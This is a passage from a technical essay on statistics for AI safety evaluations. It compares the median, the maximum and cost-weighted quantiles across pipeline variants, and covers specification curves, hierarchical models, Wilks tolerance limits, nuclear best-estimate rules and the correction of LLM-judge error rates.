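Suppose eleven variants of a refusal test give a harmful-response rate of 10%, and a twelfth gives 58% because of a bug this large. The maximum is 58%, the mean is 14% and the median is 10%. With two such bugs, the mean rises to 18% and the median is still 10%. The median becomes unreliable only when faults affect about half of the variants, but that can easily happen if the variants share code. Gringras caught the real bug by reading the models' answers next to their scores, and evaluators have to do this whichever summary rule they use.

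The third advantage is that a developer has less freedom to report only flattering results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, in *One Model Many Scores*, studied this freedom in models that predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They measured fairness by how similar a model's error rates were across racial groups. Changing only the evaluation method could greatly change a model's fairness score, so a dishonest developer could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing how to evaluate it.

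A developer who has to report the median over a published list of pipelines can't get a better result by picking one favorable variant. Fixing a single pipeline in advance offers less protection, because a developer who has tested earlier models already knows which judge wordings are lenient and can commit to one of those. A developer could also pad a list with lenient variants, but that is harder.

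### Specification curve analysis

Psychologists have a standard procedure for summarizing a multiverse, and its last step often uses the median. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described the procedure in a 2015 working paper, *Specification Curve*, and published it in 2020 as *Specification curve analysis*. A *specification* is one complete way of analyzing the data, much like a variant of an evaluation pipeline.

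The researchers first list the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. They run all of them, sort the estimates from lowest to highest, and plot them as a curve. A grid under the curve marks the choices behind each estimate, so a reader can see, for example, whether every large estimate comes from the same definition of the outcome.

In the last step, the researchers test whether the whole set of results could be due to chance. They can't treat the specifications as independent experiments because they all use the same data. If there is no effect, about 5% of 384 specifications, or 19, will be statistically significant on average. But one unlucky dataset might make a hundred of them significant at once, and the next might make none. Method Atlas' *Specification Curve*, an online guide to the method, describes a test that allows for this:

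1. Shuffle the labels that show which cases received the treatment, which removes any real effect.
2. Run every specification on the shuffled data.
3. Record a summary, such as the median estimate or the share of estimates that are positive.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled data give a summary at least as extreme as the real one.

If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the researchers conclude that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. They can test the share of significant results in the same way.

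Methodologists disagree about the value of this joint test. In R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, the developers of a software package for the method say they hesitated to add the test because it was unclear when it is appropriate. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman report a related concern that the hypothesis being tested may not match the conclusion researchers want to draw.

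In a safety evaluation, the joint test can show that results differ from "no effect", but a release decision depends on whether they are above or below a threshold. In a large experiment, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant under most specifications. An evaluator can keep the list of specifications and the curve, but compare the median with the threshold instead of zero.

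### A specification curve for scaffolds

Gringras applied the method to an experiment on how scaffolds affect safety scores. Six models answered 2,617 test items in each of four setups, producing 62,808 scored answers. In the first setup, the model answered directly. In the second, it reasoned in a loop of up to five rounds, and in the third, another copy of the model criticized its draft. The fourth, *map-reduce*, was the scaffold that splits questions into pieces. The items came from four benchmarks, which covered sycophancy (500 items), social bias (800), truthfulness (817) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (500).

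The models answered safely 72.8% of the time when asked directly, 72.1% with the reasoning loop, 72.2% with the critic and 65.5% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Much of the drop occurred because map-reduce left out the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions.

The specification curve shows how much the drop depends on the analysis. Gringras measured the drop as an odds ratio, the odds of a safe answer under map-reduce divided by the odds without a scaffold. A ratio below 1 means lower measured safety. The main curve has 18 specifications, which differ in benchmarks, models and scoring method. The median odds ratio is 0.61, the range is 0.52 to 0.73, and all 18 results are significant. A broader, exploratory curve varies nine choices across 384 specifications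 and leaves out one model. Its median is 0.72, and 92.6% of the results are significant. The joint test gave p < 0.005.

Only about 7% of the specifications in the broader curve, and none in the main one, would have left it unclear whether the drop was real. The results for the critic scaffold were less stable, with a significant effect in 43.5% of specifications. Its effect in the main analysis was only 0.6 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided beforehand to treat as practically no difference.

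The main curve covers 18 of about 5.4 billion possible specifications. That total comes from combining all the options for the 29 analysis choices Gringras lists, which cover scoring, statistics, data exclusion, answer cleaning and scaffold configuration. Gringras had planned to run between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications. The 18 all reanalyze the same experiment, so their agreement is good evidence about the analysis but weak evidence about results with other prompts or scaffold versions.

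In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh drew a specification curve over prompts. They had six language models answer three questions from a 2024 US election survey as simulated respondents, using 600 specifications that varied the model, persona, question framing and other settings. The gap between the parties pointed in the same direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications for the three questions. On the well-posed questions, however, the gap was between 1.71 and 2.17 times as large as among real respondents. An error that most variants share also affects their median, and agreement among the variants can make that median look trustworthy.

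### Why Gringras rejects a composite score

The 7.3-point drop is an average, and the effect varied widely between models. The table shows how much map-reduce changed each model's rate of safe answers, in percentage points. The last two rows give the means and medians across the six models.

| Model | All four benchmarks | Sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.6 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
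| GPT-5.2 | −8.6 | +3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.7 | +13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Mean | −7.3 | +2.5 |
| Median | −7.35 | +2.2 |

Judging by either the median or the mean, the scaffold seems to help a little on sycophancy, which would badly mislead a company that uses Claude Opus 4.6. The median is no better than the mean here because the problem is that the models differ from one another, not that one result is extreme. A developer therefore needs the results for its own model.

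Gringras also divided the variation in the 62,808 safe-or-unsafe outcomes among its sources. The choice of benchmark accounts for 19.3% of the variance, the choice of model for 1.0% and the choice of scaffold for 0.4%. Particular pairings of model and benchmark account for another 3.0%, and pairings of scaffold and benchmark for 1.2%. Most of the rest, 74.7% of the total, is variation between answers with the same model, scaffold and benchmark.

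Gringras warns against taking the 0.4% as proof that scaffolds hardly matter, because map-reduce lowers scores on some benchmarks and raises them on others, so its effects partly cancel out. The figure also looks small because individual answers vary so much. Expressed as proportions, the safe-answer rates of the four setups have a variance of about 0.0009, which is 0.4% of the variance of single outcomes that are safe about 71% of the time (about 0.21). The 0.4% therefore already includes the whole 7.3-point drop.

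To find out whether some models are safer overall, Gringras calculated a *generalizability coefficient*:

G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(error)).

Here σ²(model) is the variance in the models' underlying overall safety, and σ²(error) is the variance from models doing relatively well in some tests and relatively badly in others. G is 1 if the differences between models are the same in every test, and 0 if there are no consistent differences. Gringras estimates G at 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. Gemini 3 Pro is one example of inconsistent performance, ranking second of the six models on social bias and last on sycophancy. Its sycophancy score is low partly because the scoring counted unreadable answers as sycophantic, and 70.5% of Gemini's answers were unreadable.

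Gringras concludes that no composite score can support a decision to deploy a model, and proposes that developers publish a table with a separate rate for each property and setup. The paper's stronger claim, that a composite would have zero reliability (G = 0), goes too far, because with only six models the data can't exclude a G of 0.75, which would be fairly good. Gringras projects that G would remain zero even with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, but the projection starts from the same uncertain estimate. The conclusion about deployment still holds, because a developer should not rely on a score whose reliability could be anywhere between none and good.

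None of this rules out a median over variants that test one property of one model.

### When 40 variants in 100 show the hazard

The main objection to the median is that it can hide a dangerous minority of results. Suppose an evaluator runs a hacking test through 100 pipelines and sets the maximum acceptable success rate at 20%. The model succeeds 5% of the time in 60 of the pipelines and 45% of the time in the other 40. The median is 5%, so the model passes easily, and the median would still be 5% if the model always succeeded in those 40. The mean is 21%, just over the threshold. If the evaluator had instead chosen one pipeline at random in advance, the model would have had a 60% chance of passing.

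An attacker who can choose the setup will use one of the 40. Even an attacker who doesn't know which ones work and tries variants at random has a 79% chance of hitting one within three tries and 93% within five.

Defenders of the median can reply that the evaluator should look for the cause of such a split before summarizing. Steegen et al. did this with the fertility data and found that the result of the second study depended heavily on how they classified women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". When they counted these women as in relationships, most combinations gave no significant effect. A clearer question would have removed the ambiguity and cut the number of combinations from 210 to 70.

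In the hacking example, the 40 variants might be the ones that give the model a debugging tool. There are then two typical results, 5% without the tool and 45% with it, and the developer has to plan for 45% if attackers can get the tool. Or the 40 might share a judge instruction that counts partial attempts as successes. That instruction doesn't help attackers, and the evaluator can check a sample of the attempts by hand to see whether it is too generous.

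This is good advice, but an evaluator who follows it no longer bases the verdict on the median of all 100 variants. If the evaluator finds no cause for the split, the median is just a majority vote, which gives equal weight to a missed danger and a false alarm.

The numbers 60 and 40 also depend on which variants the evaluator included. If the evaluator adds 40 more variants without the debugging tool, the split becomes 100 to 40 and the hazard looks rarer, although the model hasn't changed. Rohrer and colleagues call the underlying mistake an "illusion of probability", a term from a survey of multiverse graphics. Readers assume that a result is more likely to be correct if more specifications produce it, even though some specifications may be better than others and many may be near copies. The alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, even if it occurs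 only once. For hazard capability, that comes close to the worst-case view, and like that view, it depends on every variant being justified.

Researchers who disagree about the list can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Rohrer and colleagues describe two specification curve analyses of teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. The first found that any association is small. The second, by researchers who disputed some of the choices, looked specifically at girls and social media and found a substantial negative association. In a different case, a critic reanalyzed a multiverse whose results had seemed very unstable. Much of the instability came from specifications that were no longer justified once the critic had stated precisely what quantity the analysis should estimate.

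Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote this essay and the original multiverse paper, intended the method mainly for criticizing published findings. Julia Rohrer had used it to persuade readers that birth order has little effect on personality, which worked because almost all the specifications agreed. In the essay, they and Jessica Hullman are more doubtful about using the method to settle a question when the results disagree, and they urge researchers not to take it too seriously. They think the approach ultimately points toward a multilevel model, which can use all the results together to estimate how much each choice matters.

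## The case for deciding from the whole distribution of results

An evaluator who reports only the maximum or only the median leaves out most of what the tests found. The maximum can be the same whether one variant in a hundred exceeded the threshold or fifty did, and the median doesn't show how far the higher results lie above it. Some statisticians and evaluators would rather publish the result of every variant and base the decision on how the results are distributed and how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it.

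*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes three social science studies under many combinations of choices. In one study, the estimated effect had the same direction in all 144 combinations, but the uncertainty interval included zero in some of them. Publishing every result also includes publishing the failures, and the paper recommends reporting the combinations that made the computation break down, which published papers usually omit. In an AI safety test, the failures are crashed agent runs and answers that the judge could not grade. If these happen more often under some variants than others, leaving them out distorts the distribution.

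### The best single number depends on the costs of error

Suppose an evaluator has to report one number, q, for an uncertain risk X, such as a model's harmful-response rate. If X turns out to be higher than q, readers have underestimated the risk, and each unit of the difference costs a. If X turns out to be lower, each unit costs b. The expected cost of reporting q is

C(q) = a · E[max(X − q, 0)] + b · E[max(q − X, 0)].

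Let G(q) be the probability that X is at most q, and consider raising q by a tiny amount. With probability 1 − G(q), the true value is higher than q and the change saves a per unit. With probability G(q), it is lower and the change costs b per unit. Raising q is therefore worthwhile as long as a · (1 − G(q)) is greater than b · G(q), and the expected cost is lowest where the two are equal:

G(q) = a / (a + b).

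The best number to report is thus a *quantile*, the value that X stays at or below with probability a / (a + b). When the two errors are equally bad, this is the median. When underestimating is 19 times as bad as overestimating, it is the 95th percentile. As that ratio grows without bound, the best number approaches the maximum. Statisticians have long known this result, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) places it in a general theory of which forecast is best under each way of penalizing errors. A newspaper seller solves the same problem when deciding how many copies to stock, since a missed sale and an unsold copy cost different amounts.

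The maximum and the median are therefore both special cases, and each implies a relative weight for underestimates and overestimates that its supporters seldom state. The median weights the two errors equally, which few people would defend for a test about biological weapons. An evaluator who always uses the maximum, whatever the distribution, treats even the slightest underestimate as worse than any amount of needless caution.

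If n variants are equally likely to be right, the maximum is the best number to report when underestimating is more than n − 1 times as bad as overestimating by the same amount. That threshold is 11 times for twelve variants and 99 times for a hundred. An evaluator who always reports the maximum therefore becomes more cautious with each added variant, even though the consequences of error haven't changed.

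Overestimating a safeguard's efficacy is more dangerous than underestimating it, so weighting overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates gives the 5th percentile of the block rate. The same variant is at the 95th percentile of the harmful-response rate.

Comparing the quantile with a danger threshold t also gives the same decision as the earlier rule of holding a model back when the probability of danger exceeds F / (M + F). Suppose "danger" means that X is above t, and the losses from a missed danger (M) and a false alarm (F) have the ratio a to b. Then the probability of danger exceeds b / (a + b) exactly when the a / (a + b) quantile is above t.

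Suppose Zhang's twelve judge wordings are equally likely to be right and the threshold is again a harmful-response rate of 15%. If k of n variants put a model above the threshold, the model fails when a / b is greater than (n − k) / k.

| Model | Wordings above 15% | Cost ratio (a / b) above which the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 11 of 12 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 12 | 1 |
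| GLM-5 | 5 of 12 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 12 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 12 | Passes at any ratio |
| MiniMax M2 | 0 of 12 | Passes at any ratio |

People who disagree about how much worse underestimating is than overestimating can still agree on the verdicts. Anyone who puts the ratio above 5 will fail the same four models, whether they choose 6 or 6,000. The exact ratio matters only if it is near 1, 1.4 or 5.

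The quantile result assumes that loss rises in proportion to the error. If loss rises with the square of the error, equally for overestimates and underestimates, the best single number is the mean. If it rises steeply only for large underestimates, a quantile can be a poor guide. Suppose that two models both have a 95th percentile of 10%, but the worst results are around 12% for one and 90% for the other. The second model is far more dangerous, but the 95th percentile doesn't reflect this. In such a case the evaluator should calculate the expected loss of each option from the full distribution instead of from a single number.

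### Hierarchical models

Ten prompts, five scaffolds, four judges and three sampling settings make 600 variants, and some agent tests cost hundreds of dollars per task. An evaluator who can't run every variant can estimate the distribution from a subset.

One method is a *hierarchical model*, another name for the multilevel model that Rohrer and colleagues favor. It treats related quantities as members of a common population. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software from UK AISI for analyzing evaluations this way. A simple version for pipeline variants would be

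log-odds of a harmful answer to item i under variant v = μ + itemᵢ + variantᵥ, where variantᵥ ~ Normal(0, σ²).

Here μ is the overall level and σ is how much variants typically differ. The variant term is a *random effect*, so the model treats each variant's effect as a draw from a population instead of as a separate unknown. Before seeing the data, the evaluator states a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for μ and σ, and the software updates it with the results. Simulating new variants from the updated model gives the whole distribution, including variants that nobody has run. The model also does *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for a variant with few results toward the average of the others, because an extreme result from little data is often luck.

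With a hierarchical model, an evaluator can anticipate results worse than any seen so far, as a rough calculation with Zhang's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows. On the log-odds scale, the twelve rates have a mean of −1.91 (12.9%) and a standard deviation of 0.59. If the effects of wordings follow a bell curve on that scale, the 95th percentile for a new wording is −1.91 + 1.645 × 0.59 = −0.94, or 28%, well above the highest rate in the data, 21.9%.

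However, the warning depends on the bell curve. The highest observed rates cluster just below 22%, which suggests that 28% may be too high. The curve also puts only 38% of new wordings above 15%, whereas half of the observed ones were above it. A full Bayesian analysis would account for the uncertainty about μ and σ, which is considerable with twelve wordings, but it would not correct a poorly chosen distribution shape.

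Luettgau and colleagues met this problem when they tested AI agents on 165 tasks. The agents usually succeeded at a task on every attempt or on none, so success rates clustered near 0 and 1. A model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results better than one that did not. Likewise, in the hacking test where a debugging tool raised success from 5% to 45%, the evaluator should include the tool as a separate effect, because a single bell curve would put many variants around 20%, where there are none.

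Pooling can also stop a large group of similar results from dominating the overall estimate. In another of the team's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them are about reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains' scores. Similarly, forty near-copies of one prompt need not outweigh five different prompts if the evaluator groups related prompts in the statistical model.

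The worked examples in *HiBayES* estimate the effects of domain, task and reasoning effort, and an evaluator could add effects for prompts and scaffolds. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up study with the same software, compared four ways to measure uncertainty. On the agent test, the hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a method that resamples whole groups of results.

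### Where the variation comes from

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies a related model directly to pipeline choices. Leaving out the interactions between choices, the variance of an average score is roughly

σ²(item) / N + σ²(prompt) / V + σ²(judge) / M,

for N test items, V prompts and M judges. Adding items shrinks only the first term. An evaluator who runs thousands of items with one prompt and one judge gets a very narrow confidence interval, but around a number that another judge might have moved by several points. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% interval therefore contained the true value less and less often as the number of items grew.

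Messing tested this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, with three judge models and 141 answers from four leading models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own but 12.4% in combination with the choice of judge. This is consistent with the large effects of wording that Zhang found on a single judge, because if a rewording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the changes largely cancel in the average.

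Evaluators can use these figures to decide where to spend money. Messing projects that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Judges also matter outside safety testing. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance on a general chatbot benchmark, in its default setup, to consistent differences in how strict the judges are.

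Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random effects, because an evaluator wants to generalize to others like them, but the judge model and the temperature (the amount of randomness in sampling) as fixed, because evaluators choose these deliberately. An evaluator should show how the result changes with a fixed choice instead of pooling the results into one distribution. Messing also requires all prompt variants to measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and scoring.

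*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction for test questions. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the particular questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who reports a quantile across pipelines likewise has to say whether it describes the variants tested or a wider set of similar variants.

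### Filling in the missing results

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a cheaper method for prompts called PromptEval. Imagine a table with a row for each of 100 prompt templates and a column for each question. PromptEval fills in a small share of the cells by actually running the model, chosen so that every template and every question gets about the same number of tests. It then estimates the rest with a formula from educational testing:

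P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ measures how helpful template i is and βⱼ how hard question j is. Averaging each row gives a score for each template, and sorting the scores gives the quantiles.

On MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the method accurately estimated quantiles across 100 templates using the same amount of computation as running two templates in full. Polo and colleagues read the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an unskilled user might get. On this reading, the 95th percentile for a dangerous capability represents what a skilled attacker could achieve.

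About 200 test runs per subject, less than 1% of the table, were often enough to estimate the median, but extreme quantiles needed more. This is awkward for safety, because a cost ratio of 19 to 1 requires an extreme quantile. The formula also assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. A jailbreak that works for chemistry but backfires for hacking violates this assumption, and the estimate could then miss a dangerous combination.

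The team also compared four models using 100 different prompts for a judge. PromptEval recovered the distribution of scores from about 2% of the gradings, and 36% of the prompts changed the ranking of the four models. In the MMLU experiment, no template was reliably best across models, so an evaluator can't assume that the worst prompt for one model is also the worst for another.

Later work has extended this approach. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) uses the same MMLU data and describes how to calculate separate intervals for variation between prompts and variation between questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) estimates how often the model succeeds on each request across different phrasings. It also reports that Lior and colleagues studied in 2025 how many prompts an evaluator has to sample for a stable estimate.

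That last quantity matters a great deal for safeguards. A harmful-response rate of 10% could mean that one request in ten always works and the rest never do, or that every request works under one phrasing in ten. In the second case, an attacker who tries ten random phrasings has a 65% chance of success with any request. Both cases have the same average across phrasings, and the same spread between phrasings if each one works for about one request in ten.

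### Tolerance limits

An evaluator who doesn't trust any statistical model can draw variants at random and use the highest result. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in 1941 how many draws this takes. A random variant has a 95% chance of giving a result at or below the 95th percentile, so the chance that n independent draws all do so is 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes above it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

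At least 59 random results are needed for a 95% chance that one or more reaches the 95th percentile; with 59, the chance is 95.2%. The highest of 59 results is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, which statisticians call a *tolerance limit*. For a safeguard, the lowest of 59 block rates is a lower bound on the 5th percentile with the same confidence.

The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on how many choices the pipeline has. Even for Gringras's 5.4 billion specifications, the highest of 59 random draws would have bounded the 95th percentile. An evaluator who worries that a bug might produce the highest result can use the second-highest of 93 draws or the third-highest of 124 for the same guarantee.

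The formula fails for a grid that the evaluator builds by hand. Suppose the grid combines three prompts, four scaffolds and five judges. It has 60 variants, one more than Wilks requires, but the 60 results are not independent, because each prompt appears in twenty of them. If 5% of all reasonable prompts reveal a dangerous ability, the probability that three randomly chosen prompts all miss it is 0.95³, or 86%. In practice, the evaluator chooses familiar prompts or copies them from earlier papers, so the prompts aren't a random sample either.

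To use the formula properly, the evaluator lists the possible options, assigns each a probability, and randomly draws a new combination for each of the 59 runs. Linde and colleagues mention random sampling as a way to handle a multiverse too large to run in full, but they prefer to preregister a small set of the most important combinations. They concede that choosing those is itself a researcher degree of freedom. A small chosen set may well be more informative, but Wilks's guarantee doesn't apply to it. By the same formula, the twelve wordings in Zhang's study would bound the 95th percentile with only 46% confidence even if they had been a random sample.

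A tolerance limit is also more cautious than a cost ratio of 19 to 1 requires. A sixtieth random variant has a one in 60 chance of exceeding the highest of the first 59, which corresponds to a ratio of 59 to 1. With 19 draws, the next has a one in 20 chance of being higher, which matches the ratio of 19 to 1. The other 40 draws add confidence that this particular sample was not unlucky.

### The nuclear best-estimate rule

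US nuclear regulators have moved from fixed cautious assumptions to a distribution of results. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to cool the fuel before its metal casing fails. A 1974 regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, set limits for such an accident, including a maximum casing temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). An appendix on how to calculate this temperature required pessimistic assumptions at many steps. For example, companies had to assume that radioactive decay would produce 20% more heat than in the standard figures of the time.

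In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised the rule to let companies use a realistic model of the accident, called a *best estimate*, if they also worked out how uncertain the result was and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. In guidance from 1989, the NRC accepted 95% as high enough. The temperature limit stayed the same, and companies could still use the old method.

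The NRC had two main reasons. Years of experiments had shown that the required method greatly overestimated the temperatures a reactor would reach. These overestimates restricted how some reactors could operate, which made electricity more expensive without a matching gain in safety. Another drawback was that stacking pessimistic assumptions produced a temperature nobody expected, with no indication of how improbable it was.

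Some reactor companies later used Wilks's formula to meet the revised rule. They ran a computer model of the accident 59 times, each time with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and compared the highest temperature with the limit. Westinghouse used 124 runs to cover three of the rule's limits at once.

The precedent supports stating uncertainty openly instead of hiding it in cautious assumptions, but AI evaluation differs from nuclear engineering in two ways. The nuclear engineers could measure how much their inputs varied, for instance in heat transfer experiments, while nobody has comparable data on how likely each prompt or scaffold is. AI evaluators also have to consider attackers who search for the most damaging combination of inputs, while the engineers were analyzing accidents such as broken pipes.

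### A set of variants is not a probability distribution

Rohrer and colleagues' warning about an "illusion of probability" also applies to this approach, which uses the share of variants above a threshold as the probability of danger. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) explicitly decline to treat the frequencies in a multiverse as probabilities. They instead represent the uncertainty in each specification's result as a distribution and measure how far apart these distributions are.

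Results can differ between pipeline variants because of sampling error or because the variants really differ. Suppose one variant gives a harmful-response rate of 10% and another gives 14%. With 50 test items each, the gap could easily be chance, but with 5,000 each, it reflects a real difference. A plot of the two rates alone would look the same in both cases.

Defenders can accept that the frequencies are not probabilities and ask the evaluator to state the weights it uses, then check whether other weights would change the verdict. How to choose the weights is a separate problem. Kimi K2.5 exceeds 15% under only two of the twelve wordings. With equal weights, it fails at any cost ratio above 5 to 1. If each of those two wordings gets half the weight of any other, the limit rises to 10 to 1, and if each gets double, it falls to 2.5 to 1. At 19 to 1, the model fails under all three weightings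 and would pass only if each of the two wordings had about a quarter of the weight of any other, or less.

An evaluator who has no reason to prefer one of several sets of weights can calculate the quantile under each and use the most cautious result. This applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule to sets of weights rather than to single variants, so one odd variant can't determine the verdict unless some credible set of weights makes it likely enough.

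The reply is weaker for choices an attacker makes, because attackers don't draw setups at random. A distribution can still be useful if X is the best result an attacker with a given budget would find. But the evaluator then has to estimate how well attackers search, which the share of successful variants doesn't measure.

### A decision still needs one threshold

Another objection is that the developer must eventually say yes or no, so the distribution only postpones the choice of a cutoff. Luettgau and colleagues criticize applying a cutoff to a single score. If a model becomes worrying at 25% correct answers, it makes little sense to call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky.

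With 400 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Without other evidence, a score of 24.9% means about a 48% chance that the true rate is above the 25% threshold, and a score of 25.1% means about a 52% chance. A developer who considers wrongly passing a model 19 times as bad as wrongly holding one back will hold a model back whenever this chance is above 5%. The model therefore passes only if it scores about 21.4% or less, so 24.9% and 25.1% both fail.

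The decision still uses a cutoff, but the 3.6-point safety margin now follows from the stated costs and the measured uncertainty. The margin also shows how much further testing would help. With 10,000 questions, it would shrink to 0.7 points. But if the evaluator has run only one pipeline, and results vary across pipelines with a standard deviation of 5 points, a claim about the average pipeline needs a margin of about 9 points with 400 questions and 8.3 with 10,000. Running more pipelines would therefore help far more than adding questions.

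How to weigh the harm from a dangerous release against the losses from a delay is a matter of judgment, and the people affected may disagree. A developer pays for a delay, while the public suffers most of the harm from a dangerous release, so a developer left to choose the ratio of harm to losses has a reason to choose a low one. A regulator can set the ratio or name a quantile. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes these as two ways to give a forecaster the same guidance. Either way, the regulator has to choose before the results are in, or the developer can look for a ratio at which its model passes.

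### Readers may not use a curve

A well-estimated distribution doesn't help decision-makers who look only at its center. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for analyzing small AI evaluations, warns that the software's users might ignore uncertainty even when the statistics are sound. The software's developers did not test this on users.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by summarizing the curve in a few figures that bear on the decision. For Kimi K2.5, these could be a median harmful-response rate of 10.3%, a maximum of 17.7%, and two of twelve wordings above the threshold. The evaluator could also report that the verdict changes when underestimating the model's risk is five times as bad as overestimating it. A manager can judge whether it is more than five times as bad without knowing what a quantile is. The complete results can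 go in an appendix, so that other evaluators can apply different weights and different judgments of how bad each error is without running the tests again.

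## Whether a pipeline choice is open to users or only to the evaluator

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests when people ask directly, and to 30% when they run the model inside a certain scaffold. An attacker can install the scaffold and get harmful answers 30% of the time. Now suppose the scaffold stays the same, but one judge labels 10% of the answers harmful and another labels 30% of the same answers harmful. An attacker gains nothing from the second judge, because it only grades answers the model has already written.

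Users can vary elicitation choices such as the prompt, scaffold, number of attempts and computing budget, so the highest result across these choices describes something that can happen. For measurement choices, such as which judge grades the outputs, the maximum may reflect only the harshest grader. An evaluator who pools scaffolds and judges before taking the maximum, median or a quantile ignores this difference. With judges, the evaluator wants to know the true rate, and can often estimate it better than by taking the median judge's result.

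### Correcting a judge's errors

Two numbers describe how accurate a judge is. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and *specificity* is the share of truly harmless answers that it labels harmless. In practice, "truly" means according to careful human graders. If the true harmful-response rate is θ, the judge flags some answers correctly and others by mistake:

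observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test wrongly flags about 3% of people without HIV, so the formula lowers the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for AI judges.

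Imagine two judges that grade the same 1,000 answers. Judge A labels 37.5% of them harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Judge B labels 13.3% harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99. The observed rates are DeepSeek V3's highest and lowest under Zhang's twelve wordings, but the error rates are made up. The corrected rates are

Judge A: (0.375 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.175 / 0.75 = 23.3%

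Judge B: (0.133 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.123 / 0.59 = 20.8%

A 24-point gap shrinks to 2.5 points. Judge A catches nearly every harmful answer, but about 153 of its 375 flags are false alarms. Judge B raises few false alarms but misses about 83 of roughly 208 harmful answers.

Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. This threshold is 80% for Judge A and 2.4% for Judge B. Judge A therefore overstates the harm from almost any real model, and would score a model that never produced a harmful answer at 20%.

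The correction also adds uncertainty. Its denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. As J shrinks, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs. Suppose the evaluator measures each judge's accuracy on 100 harmful and 100 harmless human-labeled answers. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 14% to 32% for Judge A and 15% to 26% for Judge B. Most of Judge A's uncertainty comes from measuring its false alarms on only 100 harmless answers, so grading more test answers would hardly help. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then labeling more of whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty.

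An evaluator with no human labels can assume a range of error rates for the judge, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. If Judge B's sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.90 and its specificity between 0.95 and 0.99, the true rate is between 9.8% and 20.8%. An evaluator who wants to be cautious about the judge, in the spirit of maxmin, can use the upper figure. That figure depends on stated assumptions about how judges err, whereas the maximum over a list of judges depends on which ones the evaluator happened to try.

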